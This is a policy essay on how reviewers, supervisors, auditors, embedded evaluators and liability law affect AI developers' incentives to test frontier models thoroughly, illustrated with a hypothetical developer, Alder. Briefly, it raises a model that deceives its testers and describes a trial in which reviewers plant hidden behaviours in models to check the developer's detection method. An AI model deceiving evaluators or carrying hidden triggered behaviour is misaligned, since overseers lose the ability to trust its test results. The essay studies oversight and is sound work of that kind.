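A reviewer who looks only at results can punish a developer for running a better test. Suppose Alder's new AI model succeeds at one kind of dangerous task in 2 per cent of attempts. If Alder tests it once on each of 20 such tasks, the chance of seeing no successes is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. If Alder makes ten attempts at each task, 200 in total, that chance falls to 0.98²⁰⁰, or just under 2 per cent, and Alder should expect about four successes.

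The model is equally dangerous in both cases, but a reviewer who asks only whether the model ever succeeded will usually pass it after the short test and almost always fail it after the long one. If Alder must install $100 million in safeguards after a failed review, the long test raises its expected cost from about $33 million to $98 million, not counting the extra attempts.

The long test also measures the danger better, because someone who wants to make a weapon can keep trying. If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, a person who makes 100 attempts has an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. These figures assume that attempts are independent. If the model repeats the same mistake whenever it retries a task, the extra attempts provide less information.

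### Judging the test as well as the result

A reviewer can reverse this incentive by asking which success rates each test rules out. A model that succeeds 14 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of failing all 20 attempts in the short test, so a clean result can't rule out a rate of 13 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Four successes in 200 attempts are more reassuring than none in 20, because Alder would see four or fewer only about 5 per cent of the time if the true rate were 4.5 per cent.

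Suppose the reviewer passes a model only if the test rules out a success rate of 5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. No test with 20 attempts can meet that standard. With 200 attempts, Alder's model would pass about 63 per cent of the time, and with 1,000 it would almost certainly pass. The standard gives Alder a reason to run more attempts without prescribing which tasks or tools to use.

However, a strong test needs more than a large number of attempts. If better prompts and a little extra training would raise the model's success rate to 10 per cent, a thousand attempts with poor prompts will only produce a precise estimate of a rate that is too low. To notice this, the reviewer has to know roughly what good elicitation could achieve, and Alder's own staff are the people most likely to know.

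### When effort moves to the report

A developer's staff divide their time between making models safer and convincing other people that the models are safe. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies a similar problem in employment, where a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure some better than others. One of its examples is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

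In the model, rewarding one task draws the worker's attention away from the others. The harder a task is to measure, the weaker the reward should be for any task that competes with it for the worker's time. Sometimes the employer does best by paying a fixed wage, even when it can measure part of the work accurately.

Holmström later described a related problem in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2018). An employer has one performance measure, which the worker can raise either by doing the job or by "manipulation", Holmström's term for a second activity that adds nothing of value.

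In a version for AI safety, Alder puts effort *s* into safety and effort *p* into presentation, meaning work that makes its report more convincing without making its model safer. The reviewer sees only the total, *s* + *p*, and gives Alder a reward of *r* per unit, perhaps through faster approval. Each unit of safety effort is worth 1 to the public, and presentation effort is worth nothing. Alder's costs are *s*²/2 for safety and *p*²/2 for presentation.

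Alder increases each effort until one more unit would cost as much as the reward, so *s* and *p* both equal *r*. The reward only moves money from one party to another, which leaves this overall benefit:

net benefit = *s* − *s*²/2 − *p*²/2 = *r* − *r*²

The best reward is 0.5, which gives a net benefit of 0.25. If the reviewer raises the reward to 1, Alder does twice as much safety work and twice as much presentation, and the net benefit falls to zero. A reviewer who could observe safety directly would offer a reward of 1 for safety alone and get a net benefit of 0.5. Even with the best reward, a reviewer who can't tell safety from presentation therefore gets only half the possible net benefit.

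Documentation is still useful, because an outsider needs a full record of Alder's attempts, prompts and tools to discover that a test was weak. "Presentation" covers only the work that adds persuasion without adding information. Developers also have reasons to care about safety besides satisfying a reviewer. But the danger extends beyond offices and schools. Holmström thinks pressure on BP's exploration division to be more aggressive probably contributed to the company's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP could easily measure successful exploration, but had more trouble measuring how strictly its staff followed safety rules.

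Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two ways to limit the problem without a better measure. The first is to reduce the reward for the competing task, which a regulator could do by fixing the format and length of safety reports so that extra polish brings no advantage. The second is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the others to someone else. In an AI company, that would mean separating the team that looks for dangerous behaviour from the team that has to finish the safety case.

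### Is judging easier than writing the rule?

Much of Schuett and colleagues' case for open-ended duties depends on their claim that it is "significantly easier" to assess safety practices than to specify them. They expect regulators to have or soon acquire some of the expertise needed to assess them, and to consult independent specialists about the rest.

The argument that a regulator can tell a strong method from a persuasive report is most convincing when an official can check a result without knowing how the developer achieved it. If Alder says that its filter blocks requests for weapons advice, the official can hire people to attack the filter. One successful attack disproves Alder's claim, even if nobody in the regulator's office knows how to build a better filter. The official can also easily count the attempts in Alder's test and notice that a safety case never considers what would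 happen if someone stole the model.

An unsuccessful attack is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the attackers may have had less skill, less time or worse tools than a real criminal group. A reviewer can therefore often show that a method is inadequate, but has much more trouble confirming that it is adequate, which is what a developer asking to release a model needs.

The claim is weakest for methods that only their developers understand. Suppose Alder reports that it has examined a model's internal workings and found no sign that the model deceives its testers. To judge this finding, an official must know whether the technique would have detected any deception, which is a research question. Schuett and colleagues say this kind of interpretability research could "eventually" help assess a model's potential for misuse. They also consider evaluation far from a rigorous science.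 If experts don't yet know what makes an evaluation good, an official will struggle to judge one, just as a legislator would struggle to specify one.

Consulting independent specialists only partly solves this problem, because much of the expertise is in the companies. Even experienced supervisors can approve a misleading model, as with the German banks.

A reviewer could sometimes test a method without understanding it. The reviewer could prepare ten models, toss a coin for each to decide whether to train in a harmless hidden behaviour, and ask Alder to say which models have it. Someone guessing would get all ten right only about once in a thousand tries. Alder could therefore show that its technique works without revealing it to the reviewer or to rivals. The trial would still take skilled staff and computing power, and planted behaviour may be easier to find than behaviour that arises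 by accident.

The case for having regulators judge methods instead of specifying them is much weaker where neither a direct check nor a trial of this kind is possible. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that rules may be preferable when adequate safety measures exist and people outside the companies can improve them about as well as the developers can. They point out that American nuclear regulation began with concrete rules written by the regulator's own experts and later became more principle-based. They recommend the reverse order for AI. Nuclear regulation could start with concrete rules because the experts already worked for the regulator.

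### Who could do the judging in late 2026

The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest powers of any body that reviews frontier developers. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and include requesting access to the models themselves. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit using them has 36 people. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report based on one by Politico, gives the number as 37. If the law covers 15 companies, the upper end of what the drafters of the EU's guidance expected, the unit has fewer than three people for each.

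The unit has had trouble hiring and had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. Its current head, Matthieu Delescluse, has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience in telecoms policy, but tportal reports that he hasn't worked directly on AI safety. He has said that the Commission has ways to make companies use the most advanced evaluation methods.

Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that the whole AI Office has about 145 staff, that work on the most capable models will probably require more than 150 people, and that the EU's rigid pay scales slow recruitment. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks have asked the Commission to provide 160 enforcement staff by 2030, and predicts that officials will act mainly on complaints until the team grows. A complaint might expose a company that broke a promise, but outsiders will rarely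 know enough to complain that a test used poor prompts.

The AI Office can draw on the knowledge of outside experts and company staff. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate. The Commission has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and can interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. An engineer could tell officials that a team stopped testing just below a threshold, which no published report would reveal.

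The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says one set covered security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties under Article 55. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. It could then repeat a short test with more attempts, if it had people who could elicit the model's full ability.

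The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has more of those people. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article from September 2026, reports that it has an annual budget of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff. Some came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and many took a pay cut. AISI got early access to Anthropic's Mythos model. But British law doesn't require developers to let AISI test their models or to act on its findings, so it depends on their cooperation.

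Its American counterpart, CAISSI, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until the government replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in its name. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) describes it as a tiny division with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead the centre to soften its findings, while others think it could bring more attention and money.

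Congress has considered giving the centre more money. A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte would provide $20 million a year, but FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports from a hearing that he thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million. The White House's science adviser said at the hearing that testing experts are hard to recruit because they can easily earn more in the private sector. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force has commissioned a report on AI risk and ordered work on a system for reporting incidents (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*), but neither step gives the centre power to inspect a model.

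| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and money | About 36 people on the most advanced models, out of about 145 | More than 100 technical staff; about £66 million a year | $10 million a year; no permanent leader |
| Access to models | Can require it | Depends on agreement | Depends on agreement |
| Can fine a developer or restrict a model | Yes | No | No |

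AISI has the most testers but can't order a developer to change anything, while the Commission's office, which can, has about a third as many people working on the most advanced models. An obvious improvement would be for the Commission to hire a body with AISI's skills to run tests. The Commission would still need enough in-house expertise to choose good testers and understand a disagreement between them and the developer.

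### Supervisors with access to internal documents

Suppose Alder runs the long test, sees four successes, and then submits only the results of a short test that found none. A reviewer who reads only the submission can't discover this, but someone who can examine Alder's internal records and question its engineers might.

*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* proposes giving government officials this kind of access. Wills wrote it for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and based the proposal on how governments oversee banks. Supervisors could read internal risk assessments, attend meetings and interview employees at any level without opening a formal investigation. They could also decide how to respond, starting with informal advice and going as far as delaying a release or revoking a licence if the risk was serious. A developer would have to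 accept supervision before doing certain things, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power.

This would help with methods as well as misconduct. A supervisor who had seen Birch find dangerous abilities with a new elicitation technique could ask Alder why it wasn't using a similar one. Through frequent contact, developers would also learn what officials were likely to accept, which would reduce the uncertainty that led Alder to do too little in the earlier economic example. Wills also suggests that companies that share information could receive lighter oversight, so a developer might benefit from disclosing an unwelcome test result.

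Wills wants supervisors to spread good safety practices between developers, but a company that expects its rivals to receive its new method has less reason to invent one. Giving supervisors discretion can also lead to inconsistent demands. One official might accept 200 attempts while a colleague asks another company for 2,000, and neither company could predict which requirement it would face.

Wills's main concern about officials is capture, in which a regulator becomes too deferential to the industry it oversees. The risk is greater when companies pay much higher salaries than the regulator, because officials may hope to work for them later. Wills also warns that supervisors could take on too many subjects, and that their access to company secrets would make them a target for hackers. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues that governments should use supervision cautiously,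 only where no other approach can achieve an important goal, and concludes that frontier AI is such a case.

Supervisors with access may still miss a problem. If Alder never runs the long test, there is no hidden result for them to find. They would have to know that 20 attempts were too few and ask for more.

### Safety cases with a hostile reviewer

A safety case can fail, as the Nimrod's did, when its writers start by assuming that the system is safe. A hostile reviewer would assume the opposite and look for the step in the argument most likely to be wrong.

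In Alder's case, such a reviewer would ask how high the model's success rate could plausibly be if it had no successes in 20 attempts. The answer is about 14 per cent, which would justify a longer test. The reviewer could then try different prompts, run the 200 attempts and compare the results with Alder's. A company that expected this would have a reason to run the longer test first, so that it found the four successes itself instead of hearing about them from the reviewer a week before launch.

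Hostile review works only if the reviewer has access to the model and enough computing power and time. A determined critic can always name another untested danger, so someone has to decide which objections should stop a release. That person needs much of the expertise that officials hoped to get from the reviewer.

Paying a reviewer for each flaw creates another version of the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described. The reviewer will collect easy flaws, such as missing references or unclear wording, and may neglect the assumption on which the whole case depends. A flat fee removes that temptation but gives the reviewer less reason to keep looking.

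### Auditors and their clients

Illinois's yearly audits will check whether a company has followed its own framework. If Alder's framework promises only one attempt at each of 20 tasks, the auditor can confirm that Alder made those 20 attempts and give the company a clean report, no matter how weak the test is.

The auditor also depends on the developer for business. Suppose an auditing firm's only clients are five AI developers, including Alder, and each pays it $2 million a year. If Alder switches to another auditor after a harsh report, the firm loses a fifth of its income and may find no other frontier developer to replace it. Even if nobody offers a bribe, that risk may lead an auditor with a borderline finding to accept the client's explanation.

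A state could reduce this pressure by choosing the auditor itself and paying for the audit from a levy on developers. It could also require companies to change auditors every few years. But the field is small, and each new auditor would need months to learn how a company builds and tests its models. Rotation would remove an auditor who had just begun to understand Alder's elicitation methods.

California also has laws that provide for independent verifiers of AI systems (SB 813) and create a register of AI auditors (AB 1405). Private verifiers may be able to pay salaries that a government can't, which would help with the shortage of experts. A register makes it easier to find out who carries out audits, but being listed doesn't prove that an auditor can tell good elicitation from bad. If AI developers can choose their verifier, they may prefer the least demanding one, as New Zealand's property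 developers could when private certifiers approved their buildings. To prevent this, the state would have to check the verifiers' work, for example by repeating a sample of their tests.

In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord that covers an outside auditor, internal controls and a board committee, according to an Associated Press report from that month. The accord sets no legal penalty for a company that ignores its auditor's conclusions, though the company might face public criticism if they became known. If each company writes its auditor's instructions, a narrow set of questions can also lead an honest auditor to a favourable answer.

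### Evaluators inside the company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in September 2026 that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them. According to Mint, there is a good chance that companies will agree. Anthropic committed to the idea, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment, according to the Indian news agency ANI.

An evaluator who works beside the developer's staff can see how they arrive at a result. In the earlier example of a team that stops testing just before a launch, the evaluator could notice that the score was still rising with each new prompt when testing stopped. The evaluator could also examine a model during training, when changing it may be easier, instead of after it is finished and has a launch date. The arrangement is especially useful for methods that outsiders don't understand, because the evaluator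 can learn them from the people who use them.

The same closeness can weaken evaluators' independence. They need the company's computers, models and goodwill, and after a year they may share their colleagues' assumptions about which risks are realistic. A company that invited them voluntarily can restrict what they see or ask them to leave. Government employment would protect their salaries, but they would still need a law to guarantee their access.

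Confidentiality is another difficulty. Mint reports that AISI's staff are under strict non-disclosure agreements and discuss their worries about new AI systems only behind closed doors. Companies have good reasons to protect their secrets and keep dangerous findings private. But an embedded evaluator who can't warn a regulator or delay a release can only give advice. If Alder ignored that advice, outsiders might see only that independent evaluators had worked there. Alder's report would then be more persuasive even though its model was no safer.

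### When software does the compliance work

AI systems can now do some of the work that safety laws require, and they may soon do much more. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, list tasks that could become cheaper, including attacking other models to find weaknesses, safety evaluations, parts of cybersecurity and some kinds of alignment training. They also expect AI to write transparency reports, design staff training and correspond with regulators. Some compliance costs would remain, because AI can't replace people where a rule requires them to test a model by hand, or shorten a compulsory six-month wait.

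The first group of tasks can make models safer or measure their danger better. If software can prepare and mark Alder's 200 attempts at little cost, Alder can no longer cite cost as a reason for stopping at 20. The second group mostly makes documents cheaper to produce. The extra documents can give a reviewer more useful information or make it harder to find.

The earlier calculation shows why it matters which costs fall. In the table below, "cheaper" means that the same effort costs a quarter as much as before. In each row, the reviewer sets the reward that maximizes net benefit.

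| What becomes cheaper | Best reward per point | Safety effort | Presentation effort | Net benefit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Presentation only | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| Safety only | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 1.60 |
| Both | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |

If only presentation becomes cheaper, the reviewer should give reports less weight, which leads Alder to do less for safety. A reviewer who missed the change and kept the reward at 0.5 would do worse still, because Alder would keep its safety effort at 0.5 but quadruple its presentation, and the arrangement would have a net cost of 0.125. If safety work and presentation both become cheaper, the public gains, although half of what the reviewer sees is still presentation.

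O'Keefe and Frazier propose tying the date a law takes effect to the availability of automated tools. In their example, a restriction on exporting models that could help an amateur make a pathogen would apply only once an approved tool could identify such models. The tool would have to wrongly flag no more than 1 per cent of safe models, miss no more than 1 per cent of dangerous ones and cost no more than $10,000 per evaluation. This would protect small companies from expensive testing, but they acknowledge that the tool might arrive after the danger. A more basic difficulty is that no one can establish that a tool misses only 1 per cent of dangerous models without already knowing which models are dangerous.

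O'Keefe and Frazier also discuss rewarding companies that use approved tools. Such a company might face fewer inspections, or regulators might presume it had complied unless someone showed otherwise. That would give developers a clear reason to adopt good software, but it could also turn an open-ended duty into a fixed minimum.

O'Keefe and Frazier would deny this protection to companies that manipulate a tool or give it misleading information. But a company can get a dangerous model past a tool without false information, by using the tool repeatedly. Suppose a tool misses a dangerous model 1 per cent of the time, and Alder submits 100 slightly different versions of one. If the tool's errors are independent, at least one version has a 63 per cent chance of passing. The regulator would need a record of every submission, not just the successful one.

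They also want several companies to sell approved tools, so that no supplier can charge too much. Competition might lower prices, but a supplier could also attract customers by passing more models. The regulator would have to keep testing approved tools, preferably with models the suppliers hadn't seen.

Regulators can also use AI. O'Keefe and Frazier imagine systems that answer a developer's questions almost instantly and keep its business secrets from human officials unless a dispute arises. Software that reads reports would save a unit of about 36 people a lot of time, but a developer could use similar software to revise its report until the wording scored well. The developer would have more trouble influencing a system that repeated the tests. With such a system and a legal right to use the model, an official could make the other 180 attempts without relying on Alder's report.

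## Does liability push developers past the minimum?

If a model hurts someone, the victim's lawyer has a strong reason to examine a weak test that a regulator with a small staff may never have looked at closely. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, already requires AI developers to take reasonable care. American courts usually treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability, so the threat of a lawsuit could make a developer do more than its regulator requires.

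Under negligence, a developer pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Negligence is the usual rule in the United States. Courts apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts rarely add to that list and typically don't apply strict liability to a dangerous object once the manufacturer has sold it. The law on defective products mixes the two rules, and its strictness varies by state.

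### What a better method saves under each rule

Strict liability works like the charge for all remaining harm in the earlier economic example, so Alder adopts the new method.

Suppose a court applying negligence sets reasonable care at the point where removing another dollar of harm would cost a dollar. With the old method, that means removing 100 of the 300 in harm (all figures are in millions of dollars a year). If Alder removes only 99, its safeguards cost about 49 and it owes 201 in damages. If it removes 100, it spends 50 and owes nothing. Removing 101 would raise its spending to about 51 without reducing what it owes. Alder therefore has a powerful reason to reach 100 but no reason to go further.

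The value of the new method depends on the standard the court sets afterwards. If the standard stays at 100, Alder saves as little as it did under the fixed floor. If the court instead requires 200 because Alder can now remove that much at a sensible cost, Alder spends more than before.

A court could also require Alder to remove as much harm as would be reasonable with the best available method, even if Alder uses another. Alder would then have to remove 200 of harm with either method, which would cost 200 with the old one and 100 with the new one. Or the court could find that keeping the old method was itself careless and make Alder pay for all remaining harm until it switched.

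| Rule | Cost with old method | Cost with new method | Saving | Switch at a cost of 40? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Strict liability | 250 | 200 | 50 | Yes |
| Negligence, standard stays at 100 | 50 | 25 | 25 | No |
| Negligence, standard follows Alder's own method | 50 | 100 | −50 | No |
| Negligence, standard follows the best available method | 200 | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| Negligence, keeping the old method is careless | 250 | 100 | 150 | Yes |

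Negligence can therefore give developers even more reason to adopt a better method than strict liability does, provided the court knows that the method exists. It gives them much less reason to invent one, because a court can't require a method that doesn't exist yet, and a developer that invents one may raise the standard it is held to.

### The models behind the comparison

The economist Alfred Endres and several co-authors have studied these incentives for polluting firms. *The Monopolistic Polluter under Environmental Liability Law* (Endres and Friehe, 2011) models a single firm that first invests in technology and then decides how much to produce and clean up. Under negligence, the court requires the level of clean-up that minimises the combined cost of clean-up and harm, given the firm's technology, so a firm with better technology has to clean up more.

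Let *g* be the cost of clean-up, *x* the amount of clean-up, *x*ₛ the amount the court requires and α the quality of the technology. The gains from a small improvement in technology, before the cost of the research, are:

strict liability: −∂*g*/∂α

negligence: −∂*g*/∂α − (∂*g*/∂*x*)(∂*x*ₛ/∂α)

The first term is the saving on the clean-up the firm already does. The second, which appears only under negligence, is the cost of the extra clean-up the court now demands. This is the same ratchet effect, with a court raising the standard instead of a regulator. Endres and Friehe find that, for the same output and clean-up, the firm invests less under negligence than under strict liability, and may invest nothing. The difference shrinks if the standard hardly responds to new technology.

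Endres and Friehe, in *Led on the Wrong Track?*, show that negligence can lead firms to choose the wrong kind of technology as well as the wrong amount. Under strict liability, technology that makes production itself cleaner reduces the damages a firm pays. Under negligence, a firm that meets the standard pays no damages anyway, so cleaner production helps it only by reducing the clean-up that the court requires. An AI developer would face a similar choice between filtering a model's answers and removing dangerous material from its training data. If courts judged care mainly by the filter, the developer would gain from cleaner training data only if the courts then accepted a weaker filter.

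Negligence outperforms strict liability in some models. In Endres and Friehe's paper on the monopolist, negligence often produces better results when technology is fixed, because a monopolist that must pay for all harm cuts its already low output further. Endres, Rundshagen and Bertram (2008), in *Environmental Liability Law and Induced Technical Change*, find that negligence can distort innovation less than strict liability when firms benefit from each other's research and the court sets the standard well. Dawid and Muehlheusser (2020), in *Smart Products*, fit a model of self-driving cars to the American market and find that strict liability reduces early safety investment and slows the cars' spread, while negligence encourages early investment without making the cars less safe in the long run.

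Courts can also design the negligence standard to limit how much a firm's requirement rises when it lowers its costs. Endres and Friehe (2014), in *The reasonable person standard*, find that one standard for everyone may encourage more investment than a standard tailored to each firm's costs, because a firm can then lower its own costs without raising its own requirement. Endres, Friehe and Rundshagen (2014), in *It's All in the Mix!*, study a "double negligence" rule, which requires both a level of emissions and a level of technology. When the government can see what firms do but doesn't know their research costs, this is the only uniform rule they compare that can produce the ideal outcome, and it can do so only with a research subsidy.

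These results come from models of hypothetical firms. The double rule also assumes that someone can specify the right technology, but legislators did not know what that was when they left the method open.

### When a whole industry lags

An American case shows how a court can require a better method that most of an industry has ignored. In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank the last barge in each tow. Four other tows had taken shelter after receiving a weather forecast. The two tugs had missed the forecasts because their masters' personal radios weren't working.

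In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) held tugs liable for lacking radios, even though only one towing company supplied them. A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and it gave great protection. Hand wrote that common practice is usually reasonable but never sets the legal standard, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He added that this case was easier because there was no settled custom on radios. Some companies had thought them necessary, and the court could say they were right.

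The second point matters in a field with about five leading developers. If only Birch uses a better elicitation technique, a person injured by Alder's model can tell the court that at least one competitor thought the technique was necessary, without having to prove that the whole industry had adopted it. This would put Alder in the position shown in the last two rows of the table.

But the same radio worked on any tug, and the captains of the other tows testified clearly about what a prudent sailor would do with a forecast. A technique that works on Birch's model may fail on Alder's, and each company would bring experts to say so. Hand's reasoning is therefore easier to apply to simple precautions that transfer between companies, such as checking whether a filter works in other languages, than to the newest research, where the gap between strong and common methods may be largest.

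### Why custom can still discourage new methods

Despite Hand's ruling, common practice still matters in court. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts treat failure to follow an industry's safety customs as strong evidence of negligence. This helps hold companies liable when they do less than the rest of their industry, but it may also hurt a company that does something different and better.

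Parchomovsky and Stein argue in *Torts and Innovation* (2008) that relying on custom "taxes innovators and subsidizes replicators of conventional technologies." Suppose Alder's conventional filter lets through ten harmful incidents a year, each costing victims $10 million. Jurors recognise the filter as a standard industry tool and find Alder liable in only one case in ten, so it pays $10 million. A new filter would cut the incidents to six, but jurors wouldn't be familiar with it and would find Alder liable in half the cases. Switching to the safer filter would therefore raise Alder's payments to $30 million.

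Judges may share this distrust of novelty. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) cites an experiment by the economist Kip Viscusi in which judges preferred older products with familiar hazards to new ones with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were expected to be safer.

In a small field, a developer can change the industry custom. If Alder shares its new filter and two of the other four developers adopt it, three of the five now use it, and custom protects Alder instead of exposing it. It is less clear whether Alder would want to share. Endres and Friehe (2011), in a separate paper on the spread of clean technology, find that firms have the right incentive to share under strict liability but in some cases too little under negligence. Sharing also gives up any advantage over rivals. And three companies could just as easily create a protective custom by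 settling on the same mediocre test.

### When a test becomes evidence

A developer usually isn't liable for harm that it couldn't have foreseen. Suppose Alder tests a model in March, finds that it can help an amateur break into a hospital's computers, and releases it in May without a fix. If someone then attacks a hospital, the victims' lawyers can ask for the test report. The report would show that Alder knew about the danger, and a jury might therefore award punitive damages on top of compensation. Birch, a developer that never ran the test, could say that nobody had warned it.

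That defence has limits. Van der Merwe and colleagues think a company could be liable if it releases a model without carefully evaluating how criminals might misuse it. Developers and independent experts have also publicly discussed several forms of serious misuse, which makes it harder for Birch to call them unforeseeable. Ignorance is a better defence when the harm comes from a narrow or surprising flaw, which a stronger test might find.

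Suppose there is a one in five chance that Birch's model contains such a flaw, and that a flaw would bring a 10 per cent chance of $200 million in harm. The expected harm is $4 million. A test that would certainly reveal the flaw would cost $1 million, and a repair would cost $10 million. Testing the model, and repairing it if the test found the flaw, would cost $3 million on average, so the public would want Birch to run the test.

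Under strict liability, Birch would want this too, because otherwise it would expect to pay the full $4 million. Under negligence, if courts held it liable for an untested flaw 40 per cent of the time, Birch would expect to pay only $1.6 million in damages and would skip the test. It would run the test only if courts held it liable more than 75 per cent of the time. This advantage of strict liability is unrelated to the ratchet. The developer pays whether or not it knew about the flaw, so it gains nothing by avoiding the knowledge.

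Evidence from medical devices supports the worry about records. Device makers must report injuries and malfunctions to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which normally publishes the reports. But between 1999 and 2019, the agency let makers of about 100 types of device submit some reports in summary form, without publishing them. The hidden database eventually held 5.8 million reports. Galasso and Luo find that lawsuits became more likely as public reports increased, while additional hidden reports had no effect. They also write that lawyers advise companies to think carefully before redesigning a product during a lawsuit, because the new design may help show that the old one was defective.

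### Privilege and safe harbours

Legal privilege can keep some of this material out of court. In the United States, it protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made for legal advice, but not the underlying facts. If Alder's lawyers commission a test, their memo about the results may stay secret, but engineers may still have to testify about what the model did. If a company keeps its most worrying results inside the legal department, the engineers who could fix the model may not see them.

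A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company if it meets certain conditions. One version limits the use of a company's own reports as evidence against it. Galasso and Luo note that American law generally bars victims from using mandatory medical device reports as evidence in civil cases, partly because companies might otherwise report less. A similar rule for AI evaluations would remove some of the legal risk developers take on by testing for problems, but it would also deprive victims of their best evidence.

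Other safe harbours protect conduct that meets regulatory requirements. Endres and Friehe describe Germany's Environmental Liability Act of 1991, which presumes that a facility caused a harm if it was capable of causing it. When the cause is uncertain, the operator can rebut the presumption by showing that it complied with environmental regulations. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that patients couldn't use state law to challenge aspects of a device that had passed the FDA's strictest review. Galasso and Luo find that lawsuits over such devices then fell relative to lawsuits over other high-risk devices.

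Protecting developers from liability for their conduct once they meet set conditions recreates a fixed minimum, because they gain no further protection by doing more. The RISE Act, a bill Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would have worked this way. It would have protected AI developers from some lawsuits over professional use of their products if they published model cards and design specifications. A law meant to encourage stronger methods would do better to protect test records while keeping developers liable for ignoring the results.

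### What happened with other products

Studies of other industries suggest that liability can increase research, but that the effect depends on how much liability there is and which company bears it. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared the liability costs of large American manufacturers in the 1980s with their research spending. At the sample average, liability costs raised research intensity by 15 per cent. The effect was positive at low and moderate costs but negative at very high ones. It was also stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing processes, as one would expect when courts look for defects in design.

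The study compared different firms in a single period, so unmeasured differences between them could explain part of the result. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, Viscusi later acknowledged that causes were hard to sort out and was much more sceptical of American product liability. He argued that courts dislike novel technology and make excessive and unpredictable awards. He also cited a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd that associated limits on liability with about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths over two decades. By contrast, Galasso and Luo found in earlier work that medical device patents fell when American states reduced doctors' liability, apparently because doctors then demanded less technology that reduced injuries.

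Galasso and Luo (2024) studied lawsuits against device makers by following 45 leading firms from 1995 to 2020. They compared each firm's applications to sell new devices in categories that drew large lawsuits with its applications in other categories. Once a lawsuit began, the firm became about 40 per cent less likely to apply for approval of a new device in that category. The decline lasted throughout the litigation, about seven years on average, and ended around the second year afterwards. Competitors in the same category reduced their applications by about half as much, and applications in other categories did not fall.

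However, firms didn't file fewer patents during the lawsuits, and a larger share of their patents concerned safety, although this share returned to normal afterwards. Deaths and injuries also made up a smaller share of the problems reported for devices that firms introduced during or after a lawsuit. Galasso and Luo could measure how serious the reported problems were, but not how often devices failed, because they didn't know how many patients used each device.

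The results fit both sides of the argument. Lawsuits prompted safety research, but the improved products reached patients late, perhaps because firms feared that a redesign would count against them. A similar delay would be worse in AI, where a developer may replace a model several times in seven years.

Liability had a more harmful effect when it fell on a supplier. After Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990, many patients sued DuPont, which had sold it a polymer. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compares patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. It leaves out jaw and breast implants, the products at the centre of the lawsuits. Patents for the remaining implants still fell by 36 per cent relative to other devices, because DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling to implant makers.

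DuPont's own research didn't suffer. Implants brought in little of its revenue but exposed it to a lot of liability risk, so leaving the market was cheaper than making implants safer. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices would have provided at least $4.1 billion a year in benefits, without subtracting any harm they might have caused. Congress exempted material suppliers from most of this liability in 1998, and implant patents began to recover four or five years later.

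A company that sells one general-purpose AI model to many industries could respond as DuPont did. If hospitals accounted for 2 per cent of its sales but half its lawsuits, it might stop selling to them instead of developing a better way to prevent medical errors. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where this could happen, especially if small companies build the final products and have too little money to compensate victims.

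### Harm larger than the company

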